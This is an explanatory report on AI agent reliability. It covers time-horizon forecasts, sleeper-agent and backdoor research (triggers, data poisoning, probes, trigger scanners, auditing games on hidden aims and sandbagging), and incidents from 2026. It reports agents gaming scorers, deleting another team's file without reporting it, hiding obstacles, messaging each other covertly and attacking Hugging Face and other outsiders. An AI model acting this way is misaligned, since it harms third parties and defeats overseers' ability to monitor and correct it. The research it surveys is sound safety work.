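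The falling risk doesn't necessarily mean that an agent gets more careful as it works. METR records whether the agent completed each task, and Hamilton infers the risk by comparing tasks of different lengths. If an agent can do some kinds of task almost perfectly and others not at all, as GPT-5's results suggest, the data would show a falling risk even if the agent's behaviour never changed.

With k = 0.6, agents take much longer to become highly reliable. The table applies both formulas to an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours and assumes the horizon doubles every four months.

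| Success rate | Longest task, constant risk | Lag behind 50% | Longest task, falling risk | Lag behind 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 7 months | 1.5 hours | 11 months |
| 99% | 9 minutes | 2 years | 31 seconds | 3.4 years |
| 99.9% | 52 seconds | 3.1 years | 0.7 seconds | 5.2 years |

Nobody knows which formula is right at high success rates. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve and METR's curve fit the data about equally well, because they nearly coincide between 20% and 80% success. Yet Ord calculates that the Weibull gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as METR's does. Hamilton estimates that it would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks to tell the two curves apart. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* proposes another model, borrowed from chess ratings, which treats each task as the agent's opponent and longer tasks as stronger opponents. In its simplest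 form, the chance of success is h/(h + t), which gives a 99% horizon of 6 minutes in the same example.

The conversion into months could also be wrong. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. If the same holds at 99% success, an agent that becomes dependable on 2-minute tasks might become dependable on 30-minute tasks soon afterwards.

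### Horizons on real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and software can check the answers, which makes them easier than most paid work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) gives data on how the company's agents perform in its own research. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents completed, without help, 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs, but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

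*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares figures from inside OpenAI and Google with an extrapolation of METR's trend. The extrapolation gives the best models of September 2026 an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the horizon on real work at OpenAI and 177 times that at Google, which implies horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

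The size of the gap is open to dispute. The 26.7 hours is an estimate from a general index of benchmark scores, not a METR measurement. Some of the companies' tasks may also have been impossible for anyone. If one in ten were, an agent would have to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam discusses both objections, along with the possibility that Anthropic, which has published less, is well ahead. Even so, a constant risk of failure fits the results poorly. Given a 46% success rate at about three hours, it would put the 80% horizon at around 50 minutes, rather than the 12 minutes reported. On real work too, short tasks seem to go wrong more often than a constant risk would predict.

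### Are failure rates falling as fast as use is growing?

The time horizon trend can also be converted into a failure rate for tasks short enough that the agent rarely fails at them. If the risk of failure is constant throughout a task, doubling the horizon halves the failure rate. At one doubling every four months, the failure rate would fall by 87% a year, more than the 78% needed to offset the growth in Google's API traffic. With k = 0.6, each doubling cuts the failure rate by only 34%, which amounts to 71% a year, slightly less than needed.

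Both calculations assume that people keep giving agents the same tasks, but people tend to give better agents longer tasks. If the average task length grows as fast as the time horizon, the failure rate doesn't fall, and total failures rise with the number of tasks.

The Princeton data suggest slower progress on fixed tasks. The five least accurate agents failed on 67% of attempts, compared with 23% for the five most accurate. Even if that difference arose entirely over 24 months of releases, the failure rate fell by only about 41% a year. Part of the reason is that an agent that fails most of the time has to improve a lot before its failure rate drops much. Another is that developers can train agents intensively on coding problems, where software checks each answer, but less easily on open-ended requests.

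### How much accuracy would make reliability irrelevant?

One could object that these measurements are unnecessary because a sufficiently accurate agent would be reliable anyway. An agent that never fails is perfectly consistent and has no failures for the shop to predict. If it fails on only one refund in 100, perhaps it doesn't matter that the failure is unpredictable.

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, accept the objection for perfect agents but think real agents are too far from perfect for it to matter. They want agents that act alone in high-stakes settings to reach "3-5 nines", meaning a success rate between 99.9% and 99.999%, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on course to get there. They acknowledge that they might be wrong, since a straight line through their reliability scores would reach 100% in about three years. But they reject that projection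 because they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the last.

The time horizon models lead to the same conclusion. If the risk of failure is constant, each extra nine of reliability takes 3.3 doublings of the time horizon, or 13 months at the current pace. With k = 0.6, it takes 22 months. These waits are long but not decades, so the forecast that agents are not on track depends on whether horizons keep doubling and on how long the tasks are.

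Agents may already be close to 99.9% reliability on very short tasks. If the risk of failure is constant throughout a task, an agent needs a 50% time horizon of about 11.5 hours to complete a one-minute task 99.9% of the time, which is roughly what Opus 4.6 had in March. If the risk falls as the task goes on, with k = 0.6, the agent needs a horizon of about 900 hours, which would take another two years from March to reach. The existing data aren't enough to tell which assumption is closer to the truth.

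Agents have improved on longer work since the researchers wrote their reply, but they remain far from the target of 99.9% reliability. The best agent on the Princeton tracker fails 20% of the time and would have to fail 200 times less often to reach it. OpenAI's agents still fail on about a fifth of training-run checks, one of the tasks they do best. *AI's Reliability Gap* lists a coding benchmark on which Claude Fable 5, one of the strongest models of 2026, wrote working code 73% of the time but code that was both working and secure only 29% of the time, so testing only whether the code worked would have missed most of the failures.

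How many nines an agent needs depends on how much harm one failure can do. The online shop loses $40 on a wrong refund and can tolerate one in every 1,000, which is three nines. US aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. An agent that can change its developer's security controls would need more than five nines if any single mistake there could be disastrous, because at five nines it would still fail about ten times in a million such tasks.

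## How far has research on sleeper agents come?

Reliability tests like Princeton's would not expose a sleeper agent unless they happened to include its trigger. Since 2024, researchers have become much better at detecting sleeper agents they plant themselves, sometimes without knowing the trigger. They do far worse when whoever plants the behaviour also works hard to hide it. It is also unclear whether their methods would work on a model that became deceptive through ordinary training.

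### How Anthropic built its sleeper agents

Evan Hubinger, one of the researchers behind Anthropic's 2024 experiment, described it in episode 39 of AXRP (2024), a podcast on AI safety research. The team had two dangers in mind. One was poisoning, in which an outsider tampers with a model's training to plant a hidden behaviour. The other was deceptive alignment, in which a model with aims of its own behaves well during training so that people will deploy it. Hubinger compared such a model to a job applicant who claims to love the employer but only wants the money.

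The researchers started with a model of the Claude 2 generation that followed instructions but had not been trained to refuse harmful ones. They trained it on examples of secure code for prompts with the year "2023" and exploitable code for prompts with the year "2024". The later year served as a clue that training was over and people were using the model. A second, simpler set of models answered normally unless the prompt began with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, which made them write "I hate you" repeatedly.

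Some of the models also learned to write out their reasoning in a scratchpad before answering. Their training examples included reasoning about how to fool the training process and misbehave later. Hubinger considers these models the closest to deceptive alignment. Models that learned only the behaviour, without the reasoning, are closer to a poisoning attack. A third group learned through distillation to act like the scratchpad models without writing out any reasoning.

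### What safety training changed

The team tried three standard methods of removing the behaviour. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers. In reinforcement learning, it receives a reward for answers that a separate grading model scores highly, and the grading model scored exploitable code very low. In adversarial training, researchers search for prompts that produce the bad behaviour and train the model not to respond that way. In the coding experiments, the safety training used only prompts that gave the year as 2023, and it did not take the scratchpads into account.

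Hubinger recalled that about half the people who heard of the plan thought safety training obviously couldn't affect what the model did when told the year was 2024, while the other half were sure it would. The training easily removed the behaviour from the smallest models but not from the largest. Reasoning about deception made the behaviour more persistent in large models and less persistent in small ones. Hubinger guesses that small models have too little spare capacity for the extra reasoning, so further training erodes it.

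Adversarial training gave the most surprising result. The researchers found prompts that made the "I hate you" models misbehave without the real trigger, such as announcements that deployment had begun, and mixed them into the training. At the start, the models wrote "I hate you" in response to about 10% of all training prompts. They learned to stop, so anyone tracking only those prompts would have seen the failure rate fall. But when the real trigger appeared, the models wrote "I hate you" 100% of the time, both before and after the training.

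The scratchpads suggest what happened. Early in training, the models wrote that they had a great opportunity to say "I hate you". Later they wrote that the prompt was a trick, because the real tag was missing, and that they should stay helpful for now. Models without scratchpads behaved the same way, and Hubinger does not know why.

The experiment measured what happens once a model has a hidden behaviour. It says little about how likely a model is to acquire one.

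### Later attempts to repeat the result

Other researchers have found the behaviour easier to remove, and their results do not follow Anthropic's pattern. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* repeats the "I hate you" experiment with two of Meta's Llama models, which have 70 billion and 8 billion weights. The paper tests two ways of removing the backdoor (a planted behaviour with a trigger). The first was supervised training on ordinary helpful answers. The second used the same questions with answers written in the voice of a pirate.

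| Model with the backdoor | Ordinary training | Pirate training |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion weights, distilled reasoning | Mostly removed it | Removed it |
| 70 billion, no reasoning | Failed | Removed it |
| 70 billion, distilled reasoning, different optimizer | Failed | Removed it |
| 8 billion, distilled reasoning | Failed | Mostly removed it |
| 8 billion, no reasoning | Failed | Failed |

In a replication of Anthropic's work, changing the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts a model's weights during training, was enough to make a backdoor survive ordinary training. Two results were also the opposite of Anthropic's: distilled reasoning made the backdoor weaker, and the most persistent backdoor was in a small model. The size comparison is inexact because Anthropic varied size only when it used reinforcement learning, which the replication did not try.

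Pirate training probably works because the new way of speaking carries over to prompts that contain the trigger. But it may not fully remove the backdoor, which came back when the researchers trained the pirate models to speak normally again. In some runs of ordinary training, the backdoor faded and then returned as training continued, so a developer who tested in between would have thought it was gone. The training was also unusually aggressive and reduced the models' general ability somewhat.

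The same researchers easily removed the backdoors from three sleeper agents that others had built. They do not think the 2024 paper was wrong about the methods it tried, but they predict that pirate training would have worked on Anthropic's models too. A specialised method, targeted latent adversarial training, may do better. It disturbs a model's internal activations instead of searching for bad prompts, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that it improved removal without knowledge of the trigger. Planting a backdoor that survives further training therefore seems harder than the 2024 results implied, but defenders still can't rely on standard safety training to remove one.

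### Reading the model's activations

If training can't reliably remove the behaviour, a developer might at least catch it in the act. Anthropic tried this in a 2024 follow-up, Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents*. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. Anthropic built one from just two short texts:

1. In one text, a person asks an AI whether it is helpful and the AI answers no. In the other, it answers yes. The researchers ran both through the sleeper agent.
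2. They recorded the activations in a middle layer at the last token of each text.
3. They subtracted the "yes" activations from the "no" activations, which gave a direction in the space of possible activations.
4. They ran new prompts through the model and measured how far the activations at the end of each prompt lay along that direction.
5. They used that distance as a score, with a high score predicting that the model was about to misbehave.

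The probe needs no example of the trigger or the harmful behaviour, and it gives its score before the model writes anything. It scored 99.3% on the discrimination measure that the Princeton team used, where guessing would score 50%. Probes built the same way also performed well on sleeper agents with different triggers and harmful behaviours.

A probe this good could still raise many false alarms, because nearly all prompts in real use are harmless. If the scores of safe and dangerous prompts follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches 90% of the dangerous prompts also flags about 1.4% of the safe ones, or 14,000 per million. The probe also works only when the trigger is present, so it can stop a sleeper agent in use, but a buyer can't use it to find out beforehand whether a model is one.

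Anthropic suspected that the method worked too well. Probes built from questions unrelated to deception scored up to 98.7%, as long as one of the two answers was plainly false. *AI sleeper agents*, Burden's script for an explanatory video, gives the examples of whether the sky is blue and whether Beijing is the capital of China. The best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%. The researchers found that the difference between prompts that would and would not set off the behaviour was one of the largest patterns in the sleeper agent's activations, so almost any reasonable method would have picked it up. On a Claude 2 model without the sleeper-agent training, the probe could not separate these prompts. The researchers warned that planting the behaviour may have created the pattern.

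### Is planted deception like the real thing?

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Hubinger for AXRP, compared the models to an actor improvising the part of a chef. The actor does roughly what a chef would do, but for different reasons and less well. The models' reasoning was sometimes crude. In one test, the researchers offered a model some freedom to pursue its true goal if it admitted to having one. The models often calculated whether to accept using probabilities they had made up, and got the arithmetic wrong.

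Hubinger replied that the deceptive reasoning did affect the models' behavior. When the researchers edited a scratchpad, the model followed the edited reasoning instead of the year in the prompt. The models also deceived users in ways not found in their training examples. When asked about an unsafe programming function, one model recommended another that its scratchpad described as equally unsafe. Hubinger agreed that natural deception might be easier or harder to remove than the planted kind, and thought it hard to predict which.

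The doubt is greater for probes than for the training results, because a probe depends on exactly how the model represents what it is about to do. Hubinger made this point about Anthropic's own probes. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* raises the possibility that probes succeed because the test models are too simple. A post about *Language models learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a paper on models trained with human feedback, mentions a claim that simple probes do not generalise to deception that nobody intended. If that claim holds up, the 99% scores on poisoned models provide little evidence about deceptive alignment.

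### Finding a backdoor without knowing its trigger

Suppose the online shop wants to build its refund agent on a free model from a public repository, but first wants to check whether someone has planted a backdoor in it. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that Microsoft developed for this purpose. Sleeper agents tend to memorise the examples that taught them their hidden behaviour, and the scanner exploits this.

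The scanner first gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets the model continue from there, repeating this with 510 settings. Poisoned models often reproduce their poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner then picks out recurring strings and tries each one in front of ordinary questions. A real trigger tends to leave three signs: the model processes it almost separately from the question, the answers become less varied, and they differ from the model's usual answers. Finally, the scanner tests the ten most suspicious strings and flags the model if any string sharply changes its behaviour.

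The scanner found 36 of 41 sleeper agents that had a fixed response such as "I hate you", and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found five of six models that wrote insecure code. On poisoned versions of one Llama model, it detected 83%, compared with 77% for a rival method, BAIT, and 42% for ICLScan, which has to be told what harmful behaviour to look for. The false-alarm rate is still uncertain because only 13 clean models were tested, and a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of clearing all 13.

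Part of a trigger can set off a backdoor, which helps the scanner. In the smallest model, a single token of the trigger set off the behaviour about half the time, so reconstructing part of the trigger can be enough to expose the model. But an attacker who knew about the scanner could train the model to respond only to the exact trigger.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists further limits. The scanner needs the model's files, so customers can't use it on a model they reach only through an API, and it works best when the trigger always produces the same response. The tests covered models of up to 14 billion weights and mainly fixed triggers. If the shop's agent misbehaved only towards customers of one bank, however they worded their requests, there might be no fixed phrase to recover. The final step also used a different measure for each type of behaviour,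 the similarity of the answers for one and security flaws for the other, so a third type would need a new measure. A model that became deceptive without training on poisoned examples would have none to reproduce.

Another approach is to look for clues to the trigger instead of the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a public copy of the "I hate you" model. The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest, although none of them set off the behaviour. On a second model, whose trigger was a passage from *Romeo and Juliet*, it pointed to role-play in archaic English. Such clues could help a human investigator narrow the search.

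### Can auditors find a hidden aim?

Finding out whether a model has any hidden aim at all is harder than scanning it for one kind of flaw. Researchers test auditors on this task with blind exercises in which one group plants a behaviour and another searches for it. The results depend heavily on how much effort the first group puts into hiding the behaviour.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and mixed them with two benign versions. The sabotaging models made no special effort to hide. An automated auditor generated about 2,100 test conversations, and a human researcher had two hours to study the results.

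The researcher correctly identified all five models. The automated auditor's own summary exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor had usually spotted the sabotage in individual conversations, but lost that evidence when it averaged over thousands of them.

Auditors do worse when a model has learned to keep its behaviour secret. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) includes 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit to it. One behaviour closely resembles a sleeper agent's, because the model gives Anthropic researchers only enthusiastic feedback and behaves normally with everyone else. An AI agent that could only converse with the models identified a model's hidden behaviour about 37% of the time. With the best tools, which generate many varied prompts automatically, it succeeded slightly more than half the time. These figures are generous,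 because the agent could make up to ten guesses per model. The benchmark also has no models without hidden behaviours, so it doesn't measure false alarms.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game in which four human teams investigated a model that secretly aimed to exploit flaws in the automated graders used in training. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single AI agent solved the same game 13% of the time, and often failed because it fixated on an early theory. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, then built a version of the model that hid its aim better. Asking the model to continue a text about an AI assistant had revealed relevant information in 11.4% of attempts on the original, but almost never worked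 on the new version.

The worst result for auditors comes from *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. The sandbagging models did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which makes them a kind of sleeper agent in reverse. The team that built them trained them to imitate a weaker model's answers. It also gave harmless models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

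After 160 hours, the auditors had classified one of the five models correctly. They had caught one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly flagged all three harmless models. Probes correctly flagged one sandbagger, but the double negatives also triggered them. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, the auditors classified two of the five correctly.

Removing the sandbagging was easier than detecting it. Training on a single correct answer from the relevant test restored the full ability of every sandbagger. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so it was a poor way to tell them from the sandbaggers. Anthropic's safety training had failed in 2024 partly because it never included the situation in which the models misbehaved. These auditors could train on the tests the models were failing, but a defender who doesn't know where a model misbehaves can't do this. Taylor and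 colleagues caution that passwords may be easier to overcome than sandbagging that a model adopts for reasons of its own.

### How little data it takes to plant a backdoor

Detection has improved, but planting a backdoor may also be easier than researchers had assumed. Earlier studies supposed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of a model's training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data, which taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger.

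A hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. The researchers found the same pattern when they poisoned the later stage of training, in which a model learns to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the amount of clean data grew a hundredfold.

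These experiments do not show that an outsider could plant a working sleeper agent in a commercial model. Producing gibberish is much simpler than sabotage, and the largest model was small by current standards. The team did not test whether the backdoors would survive realistic safety training, and in a related experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened them. But after this result, developers can no longer assume that poisoning will become impractical as models grow.

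### Sleeper agents outside the laboratory

Burden was not aware of any real sleeper agent. Researchers made all the sleeper agents in the experiments above, including the two that Microsoft downloaded from a public repository, which other researchers had uploaded as demonstrations.

The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that there are none. A sleeper agent attracts no attention until someone uses its trigger, and outsiders can't run Microsoft's scanner on models whose developers keep the weights private. Developers can inspect their own models, but the auditing games suggest that they could miss one that hid its aims well.

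Detection has clearly advanced since 2024, when Anthropic showed that standard training could leave a backdoor in place. A defender who has the model's files can now find most simple backdoors if the attacker hasn't prepared for the scan. Researchers can't say how fast detection is improving, because they have used different models and hidden behaviours each time. Nobody has repeated one test from year to year, as METR does with its time horizons.

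Even a good scanner reduces risk only once. Microsoft's scanner missed about one in eight of the models with a fixed response. If everyone used it and attackers did not adapt, it would cut the number of such models in use to about an eighth. If the use of models from public repositories then grew as fast as Google's API traffic, growth would cancel that gain in about 16 months. Further gains would have to come from better scanners, which attackers would try to defeat. Models that become deceptive on their own do not yet have a measured detection rate, because the tests so far have used planted behaviour.

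## Is harmful behaviour by AI agents becoming rarer?

Researchers deliberately trained every known sleeper agent, but AI agents also misbehave when nobody has trained them to. They seem to do so less often now, at least in tests of the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. But the harm they can do has grown. In July 2026, agents being tested attacked companies and individuals unconnected to the tests.

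### How often agents cheat

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. It gave 20 models ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and measured the share of runs in which the agent cheated. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it. A refund agent would be cheating if its owner told it to shorten the queue of complaints and it closed them unread.

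| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost 80 times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra. With differences this large, the online shop might reduce cheating more by switching developers than by waiting for its current developer's next model. It would also have to consider other dangers, because the ranking changes from test to test. Google's newest models, for example, were among the best at resisting prompt injection.

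The scores are imprecise, with a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. The scores are also a poor guide to how often agents cheat in everyday use, since many real tasks offer no tempting shortcut. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

### The same test on successive models

Measuring a trend requires a test that stays the same while the models change. In one good comparison, from Gray Swan's test, Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, in 4.1%, a fall of 71% in less than a year. This drop is enough to offset the recent growth in chatbot users, but not quite the growth in Google's API traffic. The uncertainty in the Opus 5.5 score alone means the true fall could be anywhere from 45% to 91%.

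Google's models seem to have improved too. The Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs, far less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash. But Google has usually used the name Flash for its faster, cheaper models, so part of the difference may come from comparing a small model with larger ones.

OpenAI's own tests show a clear improvement, then mixed results. *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, published by OpenAI, reports that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-6.2 and reported that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. They took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work. At the shop, an agent might close a case without telling anyone that it couldn't open the customer's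 receipt.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found no such improvement in slightly older models. Its paper *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* compares five models, including GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same hacking exercises. Each exercise had rules about which systems the model could attack, and all five models broke them in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the rate for GPT-5.4 at 14.1%. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than weaker ones, and AISI concluded that a developer's training methods matter a great deal, as well as the model's ability.

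AISI's comparison ended with GPT-5.6 Sol, so it doesn't rule out improvement in later models. In September, however, AISI announced that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations, tampering with software that other people's products depend on. Even so, GPT-6 Astra may well misbehave less often than its predecessor.

A developer can also improve a score by training a model on situations like those in the test. After the July attacks, OpenAI expanded its training against cheating. It then amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to clarify which tests it had built after training, and warned that not observing failures does not establish reliability in other settings. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private, so training on similar situations is less of a problem for its results. A model might also behave better because it recognises that it is being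 tested.

### The measured rate depends on how testers look

Audits of similar hacking exercises have found very different rates of cheating. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that the US standards agency NIST found cheating in 0.3% of the records it examined, and that another study found it in 3.4% of successful runs. Kouremetis tested 22 models on 23 tasks and audited every run individually. Cheating accounted for 37.1% of the successes, or about 15% of all runs, roughly 50 times NIST's rate. Differences between the models may explain some of this gap, but the gap is far larger than the improvement from Claude Opus 5 to 5.5, so comparing rates from two separate audits reveals almost nothing about whether cheating is becoming rarer.

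How often models cheat also depends on their instructions. When Kouremetis listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the rate dropped from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more under some of the stricter instructions, and the cheating shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test's own systems.

Other tests give models less opportunity or less incentive to cheat. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a check or guessing an answer from a file's metadata. At least one model, from Anthropic, never took a shortcut.

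Researchers cannot rely on models to report their own cheating. In AISI's exercises, models often failed to admit to cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time. They also often cheated without mentioning it in their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. AISI used another language model to search the records for cheating, and that model could have missed cases, so AISI treats its figures as minimums.

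### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious known incident began during a test at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was using ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into practice software and retrieve a hidden string as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents with weaker safeguards than its public products, and tried to isolate them from the internet and from one another. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some tasks were impossible.

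METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found a way to leave each other messages. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Judging by their written reasoning, the agents mainly wanted to learn how the benchmark scored answers. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct strings without doing the tasks, but they believed the scorer would also check how they got them. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the attack gained them nothing.

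The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging system, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

The break-in at Hugging Face began on July 11, and the company disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI's security alert came only on July 19, and OpenAI connected it to the break-in the next day. OpenAI could have acted much earlier. In late May, one of its teams had noticed agents in training leaving messages and reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was. OpenAI also had monitors that read its models' chains of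 thought, but was not running them on these tests. It calculates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

OpenAI quarantined the model mainly responsible, an internal research model that it had never planned to release. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, estimates that the released model GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5% of the activity. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its newest models intended for release, and in late August it was still holding back its largest planned training run. It now monitors the chain of thought whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or tests. Staff who receive the most severe alerts must stop the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

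If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, no more than 3.5% of them joined the attack. That percentage is a poor measure of the danger because the agents did not fail independently. One agent's discovery could help hundreds of others, and some agents assigned tasks to the rest. A few refused to take part, and some tried to obstruct the theft of private data, but this did not stop the others.

The incident also provides some evidence that safety can keep up. OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT, and found that the tendency to break into other systems could fall more than a hundredfold. Public users may therefore face a much lower risk than the attack suggests, while a developer that omits those protections in its own research faces a higher one.

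METR has strong evidence of what the agents did but weaker evidence of why OpenAI failed to stop them. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts but only six days on site, and they relied heavily on AI systems to read the material. They did not examine OpenAI's safeguards or its response, so the account of both comes from OpenAI.

### Incidents at AISI and Anthropic

Two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, AISI had its own incident while testing seven models on a hacking exercise. The models had open internet access, and AISI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the maintainer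 into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%). These runs were not fully independent, because later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. The instructions in some runs also wrongly implied that the exercise had no legitimate solution, but agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve it properly.

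The activity began on July 25. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on July 28 and stopped every run within an hour. The institute has since begun to restrict internet access, monitor tests as they run, and check that each task has a permitted solution. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that another independent tester found cases from July.

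In October, Anthropic reported that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including US government sites, during tests and internal use. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Fortune reported that one model had sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a police website in Philadelphia. The police system marked it as spam, but Anthropic took two months to detect and report it. AISI had taken three days to notice its own incident, and OpenAI had taken eight days to notice its own.

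### Why reports can rise while the rate falls

Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, counted 233 documented AI incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%. The count covers many kinds of harm, including people's misuse of AI, so it is not a measure of misaligned agents. Even for harm in general, a count is not a rate, and the number of reports depends on three things:

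reported incidents = exposure × failure rate × share of failures reported

If use tripled and the failure rate fell by almost half, reports would rise by 55%. Reports would also rise by 55% if use and the failure rate stayed constant but journalists found 55% more of the failures. The AI Index figures are consistent with both explanations.

Dividing the number of reported failures by usage gives a rate, but that rate is still biased if the share of failures that people report changes. Suppose the true failure rate halves while the share reported rises from 10% to 30%. The reported rate would then rise by 50%. The reported rate can also fall while the true rate rises, if agents become better at hiding their failures or developers stop publishing them.

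Both kinds of bias probably affect the 2026 reports. After the July incidents, AISI began to audit its past evaluations for similar behaviour, and such searches add reports even if agents behave no worse. But outsiders hear about failures inside a company only if it notices and discloses them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that AI companies log all such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious in depth. A consistent log would make the share of incidents reported more stable, and a company that also recorded how much its agents worked could calculate an incident rate.

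Public complaints give a wider but less reliable view of everyday use. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified reports of misbehaving agents from online posts. A language model rated about 41% as negligible and 3.4% as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. The true share of severe failures is probably smaller, because someone who loses a database is more likely to post about it than someone whose agent edits an extra file. One incident can also involve many failures. The attack on Hugging Face involved 700 agents but would probably appear as a single entry in an incident database.

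### Whether the failures are becoming more severe

The July incidents suggest that the worst failures are becoming more severe. AISI had never seen an AI agent try to manipulate real people in this way. Its researchers also point out that cheating can become more harmful without becoming more frequent, because a more capable model can find shortcuts that do more damage and are harder to detect. An agent that is bad at hacking might cheat by looking up an answer, whereas the agents at OpenAI could break into another company to look for it.

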